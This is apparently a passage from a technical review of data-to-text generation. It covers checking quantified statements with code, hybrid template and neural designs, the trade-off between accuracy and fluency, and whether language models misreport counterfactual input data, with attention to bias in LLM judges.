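Many useful statements about a table combine several values instead of repeating one. To check whether most patients over 60 have high cholesterol, for example, a program has to select those patients and count how many have it. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* introduces STAT-TO-TEXT, a task in which language models write such statements and the code to test them.

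Let R be the rows that a statement is about and S the rows that have the stated property. The truth conditions are:

- "All R are S" is true if every row in R is also in S, or R ⊆ S.
- "No R are S" is true if no row is in both, or R ∩ S = ∅.
- "Most R are S" is true if more than half of the rows in R are also in S, or |R ∩ S| > ½ |R|.

One of the study's tables lists 15 patients. Six are over 60, and three of those six have cholesterol above 200. "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200" is false because three is not more than half of six. Six patients have arthritis, and four of them do not smoke, so "Most arthritis patients are non-smokers" is true.

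The researchers used GPT-5.5 to create 100 tables with 15 rows each. They asked each of four open models to write 20 statements about every table, then a Python function to test each statement. When writing the functions, the models saw the column headings but not the values, so that they could not tailor the code to the data. The researchers then ran the code on the tables.

They also checked the statements for 30 tables per model by hand. In the table below, the first two columns of results cover all the tables for which a model completed both steps, between 78 and 95 per model. The last three columns cover the 30 tables checked by hand.

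| Model | Refers only to table contents | True, according to the code | Sample: true, according to the code | Sample: true, according to people | Sample: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 48.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.0% | 87.3% | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.5% | 93.8% | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

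Llama 3.1 8B referred only to things in the table, but the code it wrote to check its statements found only 48.7 per cent of them true. A check only for names and numbers missing from the table would have missed almost all of these errors. The 48.7 per cent figure is probably several points too low, because the same weak model wrote the code. In the sample that people also checked, they judged 56.3 per cent of the statements true, while the code found 46.7 per cent true.

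### When the checker is wrong

Some of the code that Llama 3.1 8B wrote treated "most" as if it meant "all". When checking a statement that most employees in a table had a performance rating of at least 4.0, the code found one employee rated 3.8 and marked the statement false. When checking whether at least one corn farm had used less than 645 kg of fertiliser, the code found a farm that had used 611 kg but listed it as a violation. In at least eight cases, the code reported that no rows violated the statement but still marked it false.

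Across the four models, the code and the people agreed on 91.2 per cent of the 2,400 statements in the sample. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the code rejected a true statement, and in the other 39 it accepted a false one. The code was therefore much more reliable when it accepted a statement than when it rejected one, since only about 2 per cent of the statements it accepted were false, while about 28 per cent of those it rejected were true.

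Other checkers may make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a system that answers business questions by writing database queries. One set of checks examines each query before it runs, and another examines the result. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a later test. Both sets relied on the same definitions of business measures, so a mistake in a definition could get past both.

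STAT-TO-TEXT could have a similar weakness, because the same model writes the statement and the test. If it misreads a column heading, both may contain the same mistake. It might be safer if a person wrote the tests for "all", "most" and "no" once and the model specified only the groups R and S. People would then only need to check whether the groups were right.

Even correct code can mark a misleading statement as true. For example, the study includes the statement that all patients with a diastolic blood pressure of 91 were non-smokers, which was true, but the table had only one such patient. Under the standard definition of "all", "All patients over 80 are smokers" would also be true of this table, because it has no patients over 80 and so no counterexamples. A developer can require a minimum group size, but has to decide how large a group readers would expect.

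### What passing a check guarantees

The methods differ in what they guarantee when a statement passes.

| Method | What a pass guarantees | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with truth conditions | The sentence is true of the source, if the condition is right and the code works. | Whether the condition fits the wording, and what the whole text implies |
| VERITYGATE | The declared names and numbers are on the lists, and the claim cites the required type of evidence. | Whether the prose matches the declarations and puts each number with the right name |
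| Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker | Nothing for certain, although 92 per cent of certified numbers had the right source. | The many numbers that it does not certify |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers | The number agrees with the tagged record under the chosen rule. | Whether the sentence describes that record |
| Code that tests statements | The condition in the code holds for the table. | Whether the code tests what the sentence says |

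None of these methods can establish that the source is true or that the text includes what readers need. They also do little to catch false implications, which have been hard to detect with other automatic methods too. Reiter and Craig Thomson ran a competition to find errors in basketball reports. Reiter reported that the best entry found 75 per cent of wrong names and numbers and half of the wrong words, but that no entry found any of the errors caused by misleading context.

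Reiter (2017) divides the human work of testing before release among three groups. Testers compare the text with the source, proof-readers check the language, and subject experts judge whether the text is useful. Mechanical checks can take over some of the testers' work. Subject experts may be the most likely to notice a misleading implication, such as the one about morphine, but Reiter warns that they may not have time to check accuracy carefully.

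## How much fluency and range does a hybrid system give up for accuracy?

On short inputs, the most accurate hybrid systems seem to give up little in grammar and readability. They give up more in range, because explicit rules work only on the kinds of data they were written for. The evidence comes from small human evaluations, mostly of systems that use older language models.

Hybrid designs combine explicit rules with a neural model, and they differ mainly in how much control the model has over the text. In some, the model only edits finished sentences. In others, it writes everything except the data values, or writes freely but is steered to keep to the source. The model can also write the rules in advance and play no part when the system produces text.

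### Editing template sentences

A neural model has less room for error if it starts from sentences that are already true. Kasner and Dušek (2022), in *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation*, wrote one plain template for each relation in the data. They needed 354 for WebNLG, the dataset of knowledge-graph triples, and eight for the restaurant attributes in E2E. Three neural networks then edited the filled-in sentences. For the invented basketball game, the steps would be:

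1. The templates produce "North beat South 103-95. Okoro had 17 rebounds. Reyes had 27 points. Okoro had 23 points. Reyes had 5 rebounds."
2. The first network changes the order so that facts about the same player are next to each other.
3. The second network decides which neighbouring facts should share a sentence.
4. The third network writes the final text: "North beat South 103-95. Reyes had 27 points and 5 rebounds. Okoro had 23 points and 17 rebounds."

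The networks learned these steps from Wikipedia rather than from WebNLG or E2E, so they couldn't pick up the additions and omissions of the crowd workers who wrote those two datasets. The researchers took 934,000 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, used other models to break them into simple sentences, and trained the networks to put the paragraphs back together.

Editing brought the text closer to human writing. It raised the bare templates' BLEU score from 37.2 to 42.9 on WebNLG and from 24.2 to 36.0 on E2E. The best fine-tuned system at the time scored 66.1 on WebNLG.

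Kasner and Dušek also counted the errors in 100 outputs for each dataset. The E2E texts had no hallucinations or omissions and only one case of facts merged wrongly. The WebNLG texts had three hallucinations and two omissions, but 39 wrong merges. Dušek (2023) gives an example in *Robust Data-to-text Generation with Pretrained Language Models*, a talk about the same pipeline. The templates produced correct statements that the Alfa Romeo 164 was assembled in Italy and that Italy's capital is Rome, but the networks merged these into the claim that the car "was assembled in Italy's capital, Rome". The source doesn't support that claim, so it is also a hallucination, although the researchers counted such errors separately.

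E2E was probably safer because every fact in an input describes the same restaurant. A box score is more like a WebNLG input, which can describe several entities. The networks could merge "Reyes had 27 points" with "Okoro had 17 rebounds" and credit Reyes with both figures.

Dividing the editing into steps prevented many errors. When a single network did all the editing in one step, the number of hallucinations in the WebNLG texts rose from 3 to 28, and the E2E texts repeated facts 79 times. Editing was also risky in the 2024 GEM competition, where the system that used a T5 model to rephrase text written by rules had the lowest accuracy scores.

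### Leaving the values to a program

In the main method of *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, the model composes its own sentences but leaves the values to a program. For the invented game, it might write:

> North beat South NORTH.POINTS-SOUTH.POINTS. Reyes had REYES.POINTS points and REYES.REBOUNDS rebounds before a home crowd.

The program can't print "7 rebounds" here, because no field contains a 7. It would print "17 rebounds" if the model chose OKORO.REBOUNDS by mistake, and it would leave in the mention of the home crowd. The model can also write a formula, such as NORTH.POINTS − SOUTH.POINTS for the winning margin, so the program does the arithmetic.

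The models rarely chose the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 summaries of RotoWire basketball games and judged 99.8 per cent correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.5 per cent for GPT-4. A simple program that searched the finished texts for values and guessed their fields was right for only 35 and 46 per cent of them respectively, presumably because many cells in a box score contain the same number. The researchers' check covered only the choice of field, and they acknowledge that the words around a correct value can still be false.

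They measured the loss of fluency only indirectly, using BLEU, which scores similarity to human-written texts. On RotoWire, with one example in the prompt, GPT-4's score fell from 9.1 to 7.0 when it wrote references directly, but only to 8.3 when it first wrote an ordinary summary and then converted it. On short biographies of fictional people, the score rose from 32.4 to 36.8 with direct references and to 37.6 with conversion. These figures don't suggest a large loss of fluency, but no one asked readers to rate the texts.

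In the worst setting, 4 per cent of the texts had at least one reference that the program could not resolve, so it printed "undefined" instead. This is the same kind of fault as the unfilled labels in Gannett's sports stories, and readers can at least see it.

The references also made checking faster. Sixty people looked for planted errors in game summaries. When they could hover over a number to see which cell it came from, they took 20 per cent less time to reach a decision, but they were no better at finding the errors.

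*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to answer questions from documents such as aircraft maintenance manuals. The model writes freely until it opens a bracket to start a quotation. The program then sets the probability of every next word to zero unless it continues a passage in the source or closes the bracket. This guarantees that every quotation appears word for word in the source.

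If the source were the invented box score, the model could quote 5 or 17 as Reyes's rebounds, but not 7. The guarantee doesn't make a quotation relevant, and it doesn't cover what the model writes outside brackets. Signé and colleagues report that models only trained or told to quote could get fewer than 40 per cent of quotations exactly right in technical subjects. Their method got nearly all of them right but scored somewhat lower on measures of fluency.

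### Steering the choice of words

A third approach lets the model write any word but changes the probabilities in favour of the source. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate whether a partly written text matches the data. The score of each possible next word is

score = P(word | source, text so far) × P(match | source, text so far, word)^λ

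The first probability comes from the generator and the second from the critic. The weight λ sets the critic's influence, and was 0.25 for WebNLG.

Suppose the generator has written "Reyes had 27 points and" and gives "7" a probability of 0.15 and "5" a probability of 0.10 as the next word. The critic estimates the chance that the text matches the data at 0.1 if the next word is "7" and 0.9 if it is "5".

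| Next word | Generator | Critic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.15 × 0.1^0.25 = 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.10 × 0.9^0.25 = 0.097 |

The correct number wins narrowly. If the critic had assigned the 7 a probability of 0.3, the 7 would have scored 0.111 and the system would have printed it. Steering therefore makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Lango and Dušek added critics to BART, a small language model that they had fine-tuned on WebNLG. Five experts then read the texts for 100 inputs without knowing which version had produced them. With the simplest critic, the share of texts with a major hallucination, meaning a fact that the data did not support, fell from 40 to 30 per cent. The share with grammar errors or wording that was hard to read fell from 20 to 17 per cent, so the critic made the texts more accurate without making them less fluent. The critic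 was limited to comparing the five words to which BART gave the highest probability at each step.

Newer methods don't use a critic. In *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) add a bonus to the score of every word that occurs in the source, before the model converts scores into probabilities. A bonus of 1 multiplies a word's probability by about 2.7 relative to words without a bonus. In the example above, this would raise "5" to 0.27, compared with 0.15 for "7", before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

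The simplest version can't help the model choose between the two players' rebounds, because Okoro's "17" would get the same bonus as "5". A more refined version gives larger bonuses to source words the model attends to more, so it may fail, as a copy mechanism does, when the model attends to the wrong row.

Three experts rated the refined version at 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.03 for the better of two other steering methods. Its fluency was about the same, at 4.18 compared with 4.21. The experts did not rate texts from an unsteered model, so the ratings don't show how steering affects fluency. The tests used news articles and questions about passages, not tables.

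*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) examines this trade-off in conversations based on supplied facts. When Llama 2 always chose the most likely next word, a judge model rated 86.9 per cent of its replies as faithful. When it chose at random among several likely words, its replies were more varied, but only 75.3 per cent were rated faithful.

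Yang and colleagues then combined two predictions for each word, one made with the supplied facts and one without, giving more weight to the first when the two disagreed. With this method, 90.8 per cent of replies were faithful, and the language was almost as varied as with random choice. Some of the original trade-off therefore came from the method of choosing words. Whether the new method would suit game reports is less clear, because a prediction made without the box score could favour "before a home crowd", the kind of stock phrase that causes errors.

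### Having a model write the rules

In the fourth design, a language model writes a program in advance, and the program then generates every text alone. For the invented game, the program might contain these two lines of Python:

```
top = max(players, key=lambda p: p.points)
text = f"{top.name} led all scorers with {top.points} points and took {top.rebounds} rebounds."
```

The first line finds the player with the most points, and the second puts that player's values into a sentence. The program would print "Reyes led all scorers with 27 points and took 5 rebounds." It can't credit Reyes with Okoro's rebounds, because the name and both numbers come from the same row.

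The model can still make a mistake when it writes the code. If it adds "before a home crowd" to the second line, every report will mention a home crowd. But a developer can correct this with one change, as with any template.

A more limited version of this idea keeps the human-written rules and has a model proofread them. *Integration of LLM Quality Assurance into an NLG System* (2025) applies this to a generator of German basketball reports, where one rule contained the misspelling "Doubl-Double". After the model suggests a correction, the method uses a second prompt to check whether the new version has better spelling and grammar.

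### Why the first machine-written rules hallucinated

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) had Llama 3 write rules from the WebNLG training examples. Each rule was a piece of code, typically five lines long, for one combination of relations. The researchers ran the code and accepted the rule if its output was within five single-character changes of the reference text. Otherwise, the model had two chances to correct the rule before starting again.

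This produced 3,408 rules in under seven hours. The model then invented examples for other combinations of relations and wrote about 110,000 more rules from them.

Five experts checked the texts for 75 inputs. They found major hallucinations in 13 per cent of the texts produced by the rules, 7 per cent of those by Llama 3 when prompted directly, and 33 per cent of those by fine-tuned BART. The first two figures are about ten and five texts, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Still, it is surprising that the rules produced any hallucinations.

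Warczyński and colleagues suspect that errors accumulated. The reference texts that Llama 3 generated may have contained hallucinations, and the model may then have made more mistakes in the code.

The acceptance test probably made the problem worse. Suppose the reference text for the invented game ended with "before a home crowd". A faithful rule would leave this phrase out and fail, because its output would be 20 characters shorter than the reference, while a rule with the phrase written into it would pass. The test therefore required rules to reproduce any substantial addition in a reference, whether a person or a model had written it.

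The 110,000 extra rules had almost no effect on the automatic scores, so the system might have lost little without them. The researchers did not test whether leaving them out would have reduced hallucinations. They asked a programmer to repair five of the faulty texts by editing the rules, which took an average of three minutes per text.

### Five agents and no reference texts

A later system by Lango and Dušek, described in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, needs no reference texts. Five agents, most of them simply a language model with a particular set of instructions, divide up the work:

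1. The Test Engineer invents sets of triples until every relation in the data appears in at least three tests.
2. The Software Architect plans the program and lists the functions it needs.
3. The Software Engineer writes the functions one at a time.
4. The Evaluator runs the program on the tests and asks a language model whether each text reports all the facts and nothing else.
5. The Code Analyst studies the failures and decides whether to rewrite certain functions or start again with a new design.

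The cycle repeats until the program passes every test or reaches a limit of 10 rounds for GPT-4.1 and 25 for the other models. For WebNLG, this produced 16 programs, one for each subject area, averaging 168 lines each. They are far easier to read than a set of over 113,000 separate rules. The new test also compares each text with the data, so it doesn't reward a program for copying a reference writer's additions.

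Six experts checked the texts for 100 WebNLG inputs and found no hallucinations in those produced by programs that GPT-4.1 had written. Llama 3.3, prompted directly, had major hallucinations in 5 per cent of its texts and minor ones, such as misspelled names, in 7 per cent. Both systems left something out of 6 per cent of their texts. The experts found grammar errors or hard-to-read wording in 19 per cent of the programs' texts and 22 per cent of Llama 3.3's.

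Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The comparison also changed both the model and the method, because GPT-4.1 wrote the programs but a different model wrote the competing texts. The experts did not check any texts that GPT-4.1 had written directly.

Llama 3.3 also wrote a set of programs, which allows a fairer comparison. An LLM judge assessed these programs and Llama 3.3's direct output on the WebNLG test set:

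| | Programs written by Llama 3.3 | Texts written by Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with an addition | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Texts with an omission | 12.6% | 8.0% |
| Grammatical texts | 63.5% | 75.2% |

Having this model write programs brought no improvement and clearly made the grammar worse. So the good results in the human check probably depended on GPT-4.1 being better at programming.

### Results on unfamiliar data

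The programs did less well on the GEM competition's factual, fictional and counterfactual inputs. The counterfactual inputs attach swapped facts to real names. The table compares GPT-4.1's programs with direct output from Llama 3.3, with the programs' figure first in each cell.

| Data | Texts with an addition | Texts with an omission | Grammatical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG test set | 2.9% / 4.4% | 11.1% / 8.0% | 73.4% / 75.2% |
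| GEM, factual | 3.4% / 2.7% | 10.8% / 7.6% | 73.0% / 98.4% |
| GEM, fictional | 3.6% / 1.8% | 9.8% / 9.6% | 73.8% / 93.7% |
| GEM, counterfactual | 6.9% / 20.9% | 12.8% / 8.0% | 51.7% / 81.8% |

On fictional data, the programs added information in twice as many texts as Llama 3.3 did, although both rates were low. On counterfactual data, they did so in only a third as many. Their grammar was worse on all three kinds of GEM data.

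These figures need caution because the judge was Llama 3.3, which may have favoured its own writing. The other systems' grammar scores were nearly the same on the WebNLG test set and the factual GEM data, which suggests that the inputs were very similar, but Llama 3.3's direct output rose from 75.2 to 98.4 per cent grammatical. The reason is unclear, so the programs' true disadvantage in grammar on real facts could be as little as 2 percentage points or as much as 25.

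Some programs stopped with an error on the GEM data because its date formats differed from WebNLG's. A basketball program could fail in the same way if a new data supplier sent "27 pts" instead of "27". A prompted model would probably handle either change.

### Speed, tracing and repair

Once written, GPT-4.1's programs generated the texts for the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor. BART took 249 seconds on a graphics processor, and Llama 3.3 took 6,360. The 7 seconds don't include the time spent writing the programs, so the time saved matters most to an organisation that produces a lot of text from the same kind of data.

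The researchers tested whether people could understand the code by recruiting two software engineers, one with two years' experience and the other with more than ten. They showed the engineers 25 inputs and their texts, with one word highlighted in each text, and asked which line of the program had produced the word. An answer counted as correct if deleting that line removed the word from the text. Both engineers got every answer right, taking an average of 9.6 seconds.

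The engineers then repaired the program for every text in which the experts had found an omission, without help from AI and nearly always in under five minutes. Nobody could repair a neural generator this way. The engineers also noticed some unused code in the programs. Two people is a small sample, and a developer would still need to rerun the tests after each repair, since changing a line can affect other texts.

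### What limits the range of inputs

Each design is limited by a different kind of preparation. Kasner and Dušek's editing pipeline needs a template for every relation, which is manageable for eight restaurant attributes but much harder for a dataset like ToTTo, whose Wikipedia tables cover many topics.

Dušek describes an attempt to replace the handwritten templates with a network trained on descriptions of about 1,500 relations. On WebNLG, the estimated number of hallucinations per text rose slightly, from 0.148 to 0.166. The network sometimes got the meaning of a relation's name wrong. For example, it treated "sport country" as meaning that an athlete was born in Morocco, when it meant that she played for Morocco.

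Symbolic references work with any data that has labelled fields, but they require a model that can use the labels correctly. GPT-3.5 was unreliable at converting ordinary text into text with references. Steering requires access to the model's word probabilities, which companies often don't provide for commercial models. It can also fail when the source contradicts what the model has learned. On questions designed to create such conflicts, Zhang and colleagues' method got at most 35 per cent right with Llama 3, compared with 87 per cent for a rival method.

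Machine-written rules have the narrowest range. The system from Warczyński and colleagues has no rules for relations missing from its training data. The five agents can write a program for new relations without example texts, but must do so before the data arrives. More seriously, the researchers tested both systems only on short inputs, where the program should report every fact. A program that summarizes basketball games would also have to choose among hundreds of records, and nobody has shown that the agents can write one that chooses well.

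When a rule-based system receives input that none of its rules cover, its developers can choose which drawback to accept. The system from Warczyński and colleagues prints the subject, relation and object in a row, which would give "Reyes rebounds 5". This preserves the fact but is clumsy. Leaving the fact out would keep the text fluent but make it incomplete, and stopping with an error would leave the reader with no text.

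### Saying less

A system can also become more accurate by including less information, as when the filter in VERITYGATE removed claims from explanations of credit card recommendations. The hybrid designs mostly avoid losing much information this way. In the test with symbolic references, a model tried to answer questions about scientists using only their generated obituaries. With two examples in the prompt, it found no answer to 6.8 per cent of the questions when the obituaries used symbolic references, compared with 5.5 per cent when they did not.

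The apparent loss was larger when Kasner and Dušek removed training examples that an entailment model classified as unfaithful. On WebNLG, this halved the estimated number of hallucinations per text, from 0.148 to 0.073, but tripled the estimated share of facts omitted, from 5.1 to 15.2 per cent. The entailment model probably overestimated the loss, because Kasner and Dušek found only two omissions with either version when they read 100 outputs themselves.

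### Does accuracy have to cost fluency?

If greater accuracy always reduced fluency, systems with fewer hallucinations would produce more disfluent texts. The table below gives the results of the human checks on WebNLG, which test this prediction. BART's figures in the first row are identical in the 2023 and 2025 studies, which suggests that both used the same 100 inputs.

| System | Inputs checked | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Disfluencies |
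|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 100 | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| BART with the simplest critic | 100 | 30% | 20% | 17% |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 | 100 | 5% | 6% | 22% |
| Programs written by GPT-4.1 | 100 | 0% | 6% | 19% |
| Fine-tuned BART | 75 | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| Prompted Llama 3 | 75 | 7% | 7% | 19% |
| Rules written by Llama 3 | 75 | 13% | 8% | 13% |

There is no sign of the expected trade-off between accuracy and fluency. Rates of major hallucination range from 0 to 40 per cent, but rates of disfluency range only from 13 to 22 per cent. With 100 texts, a rate of 20 per cent could be off by about 8 points in either direction, so most of the differences in fluency could be due to chance. The critic reduced both kinds of error, and GPT-4.1's programs had fewer of both than Llama 3.3.

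The editing pipeline isn't in the table because its results are counts of errors rather than of faulty texts. Its 100 WebNLG outputs had 42 hallucinations or wrong merges, 2 omissions and 16 faults of grammar or style. The pipeline is about as disfluent as the systems in the table and much less accurate than the best of them.

However, a text can have no disfluencies and still be dull. A yes-or-no check for disfluencies would probably find nothing wrong with the repetitive sentences about players in the 2017 basketball templates. GEM's crowd workers, who rated fluency on a scale, scored the handwritten rules well below the best prompted system. Machine-written rules may have a similar disadvantage that the experts' yes-or-no questions could not reveal. On short inputs, a hybrid system can therefore be accurate without giving up correct grammar, but its text may still be less varied.

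The comparison models also limit how far these results apply to current systems. BART dates from 2019, Llama 3.3 from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from early 2025. The study of symbolic references used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the recent work on steering used models with at most 14 billion parameters. A hybrid system would now have to improve on the newer Nemotron-3-Ultra, which got every name, value and relation right in its hand-checked texts but sometimes added unsupported details.

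Newer models could also write better programs, as GPT-4.1 did compared with Llama 3.3. A fair test would have one current model write texts directly from the data and also write a program that generates texts from the same data. People would then check both sets of texts for errors and monotony.

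## Do models misreport data that they believe to be false?

Recent open-weight models report false data almost as faithfully as true data, at least when the input contains only a few facts. They sometimes replace a false value with the true one. A poorly chosen LLM judge can make the overall difference in faithfulness look more than three times as large as a better judge does.

### When memory and source disagree

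A language model learns many facts in training, and the data in a prompt may contradict some of them. Suppose a source gives 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, which took place in 1620. A faithful text would repeat the false date, so a text that says 1620 is unfaithful even though it is true.

When the input data is accurate, a correct date in the text could have come from either the data or the model's memory. Researchers can separate the two with counterfactual and fictional inputs, like those in the GEM competition. Counterfactual inputs swap real entities, so they may contradict what the model learned. Fictional inputs avoid this conflict by using made-up entities.

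If contradiction itself causes errors, texts about counterfactual inputs should be less faithful than texts about fictional ones. If models simply do better with familiar facts, both kinds should be about equally faithful.

Axelsson and Skantze (2023) ran an early version of this experiment in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*. They took 70 sets of seven Wikidata triples about people and made a counterfactual and a fictional version of each set. They had GPT-3.5 describe all 210 sets and checked the texts by hand.

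| Input | Triples reported | Triples left out | Triples contradicted | Texts with added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

GPT-3.5 contradicted factual triples most often, the opposite of what we would expect if conflicts with memory caused the errors. In pairwise comparisons, the only significant differences were between factual and fictional inputs. But there were so few errors that the study could easily have missed a small effect.

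### The Czech and Slovak experiment

Peter Kochelka and three colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They started with questions about Czech and Slovak topics that native speakers had written using local Wikipedia articles. Language models turned the questions and answers into triples and labelled each entity by type, such as person, place or date. The researchers then swapped entities of the same type at random, or replaced them with invented ones. This produced 2,847 sets of one to nine triples, of which 1,023 were factual, 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional.

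Nine open-weight models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, described every set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a related Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers. Their instructions were to use only the given information and to keep numbers and dates unchanged. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored the 102,492 texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

The researchers also tested separately whether each model judged an input to be false. They asked it five times to classify each set as factual, counterfactual or fictional, and used the most common answer. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was right 54.2 per cent of the time. The three smallest models were right 33 to 36 per cent of the time, which is about the same as guessing.

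The table gives the average faithfulness scores for the 912 sets that had all three versions.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Before rounding, counterfactual inputs lowered the average by 0.049, about the same as if one text in 20 lost a single point. Fictional inputs, which contradict nothing the models learned, lowered it by 0.030, so contradiction itself may account for only about 0.02.

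Fluency fell by 0.071, more than faithfulness did, perhaps because random swaps produce facts that are hard to put into words. In one example, the northernmost national park in the Czech Republic is named "main railway station building in Prague".

Grouping the texts by the models' own classifications gives less consistent results. Large models scored 4.94 on inputs they classed as factual and 4.92 on those they classed as counterfactual. Medium models scored higher on inputs they classed as counterfactual, at 4.80 compared with 4.72. Small models together scored 3.88 on inputs they classed as factual and 3.44 on those they classed as counterfactual, although two of the three were individually more faithful to the latter. The combined scores misleadingly suggest a strong effect of disbelief, partly because Gemma 4 E2B, the most faithful of the three, classed 94 per cent of all inputs as factual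 and so raised the average for that group.

### How a judge's bias can look like a model's

A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, scored the same texts as Kimi, so any difference between their scores must come from the judges. Counterfactual inputs lowered the faithfulness scores DeepSeek gave by 0.177, more than three times as much as they lowered Kimi's.

The gap that a judge measures has two parts:

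measured gap = true gap + (judge's error on counterfactual texts − judge's error on factual texts)

If a judge scores all texts too low by the same amount, the comparison isn't affected, because the errors cancel out. But suppose every text deserves 4.5, and the judge scores only the counterfactual ones 0.15 too low. The results would show a gap of 0.15, and a researcher could easily conclude that the models had trouble reporting false data.

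The researchers used human labels to help decide which judge to trust. They scored 540 texts themselves, without seeing the judge's scores or which model had written each text, and used these labels to improve the judge's instructions. They then scored another 108 texts that they had not used to improve the instructions. They measured agreement between their scores and the judge's with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

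| Judge | Agreement on the 540 texts | Agreement on the 108 new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the researchers but was too expensive to use on every text. DeepSeek's sharp drop suggests that the instructions, which the researchers had refined using DeepSeek, fitted the first sample too closely. DeepSeek's bias would have been easy to miss without the extra checks, because 80.9 per cent of its scores on the first sample were within one point of the human scores.

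The evidence that disbelief causes hallucination would also have looked convincing if only DeepSeek had labelled the errors. DeepSeek reported unsupported information in 3.2 per cent of large models' texts about inputs that those models had classed as factual, and in 10.7 per cent of their texts about inputs they had classed as counterfactual. Kimi's figures were 0.6 and 0.7 per cent respectively.

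Kimi's scores were also biased, exceeding the human labels by 0.35 for factual inputs and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This difference of 0.19 is about four times the 0.049 gap between Kimi's scores for the two kinds of input. Correcting for it would make the models appear slightly more faithful to counterfactual data than to factual data. That correction is probably too large, because the researchers deliberately included many poor texts in the labelled samples, but the true effect could still be zero.

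The evidence doesn't suggest that DeepSeek marks down statements for contradicting its own knowledge. When the researchers asked it to classify the sentences it was scoring, it labelled 44.7 per cent of the counterfactual ones as factual. It was also no harsher than people on the sentences it classified as counterfactual.

Other judges do have this problem. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told LLM judges to mark answers against them. On a set of science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3. The judges' main mistake was to reject answers that matched the wrong reference. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with what the judge would have answered, which is strong evidence that conflicting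 knowledge was the cause. A researcher who used GPT-4o to score counterfactual texts might therefore find a large effect even if the generator had made no mistakes.

### Cases where a model overrode the data

Some errors in the Czech and Slovak experiment clearly came from memory. When the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620. When the data gave 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, the same model rejected the date because it was before his birth. Another model, Tiny Aya, left out the made-up fact that Austria's short name is "PIENAP" and wrote that Austria, officially the Republic of Austria, is a country in the heart of Europe.

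Readers can at least tell from the rejected album date that there is a problem, but not from the corrected battle date, so someone using the text to find mistakes in a database would miss the error in the battle date.

Kochelka and colleagues did not count how often models replaced false data with the true fact, but Kimi's error labels suggest that large models seldom did. Kimi found a wrong entity or value in 0.7 per cent of their texts about inputs they had classed as counterfactual, compared with 0.6 per cent for inputs they had classed as factual.

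The researchers also tried adding a paragraph to the prompt, warning the models that some inputs contradict common knowledge and telling them to treat every triple as authoritative, without correcting it, hedging or refusing. The average score fell by only 0.012, and nearly half of the texts were identical to the earlier ones. The original prompt already required exact values, so the new paragraph may have added little.

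Llama 4 Scout's average fell from 4.77 to 4.59. The largest score changes in this test came from formatting in Upper Sorbian, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model corrected more facts.

### Why other studies found larger effects

When Llama 3.3 judged its own texts on the GEM inputs, it found additions in 20.9 per cent of the counterfactual texts, 18 points more than in the factual texts. The rule-based programs in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* provide a control, because they have no beliefs about the data and the same judge scored their texts. For the programs that GPT-4.1 wrote, the rate of additions was still 3.5 points higher in the counterfactual texts than in the factual texts.

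That rise must come from the judge or some other difficulty with swapped data. If the same problem affected Llama 3.3's texts equally, it would explain only about a fifth of their increase. So Llama 3.3 may really have altered or added to many counterfactual inputs, although nobody checked these texts by hand.

The language models' human ratings also fell on the GEM competition's counterfactual data, and an LLM judge's bias can't explain that drop. Scores from the LLM judges that Sedoc and colleagues used fell less than human ratings did, so LLM judges don't always exaggerate the effect.

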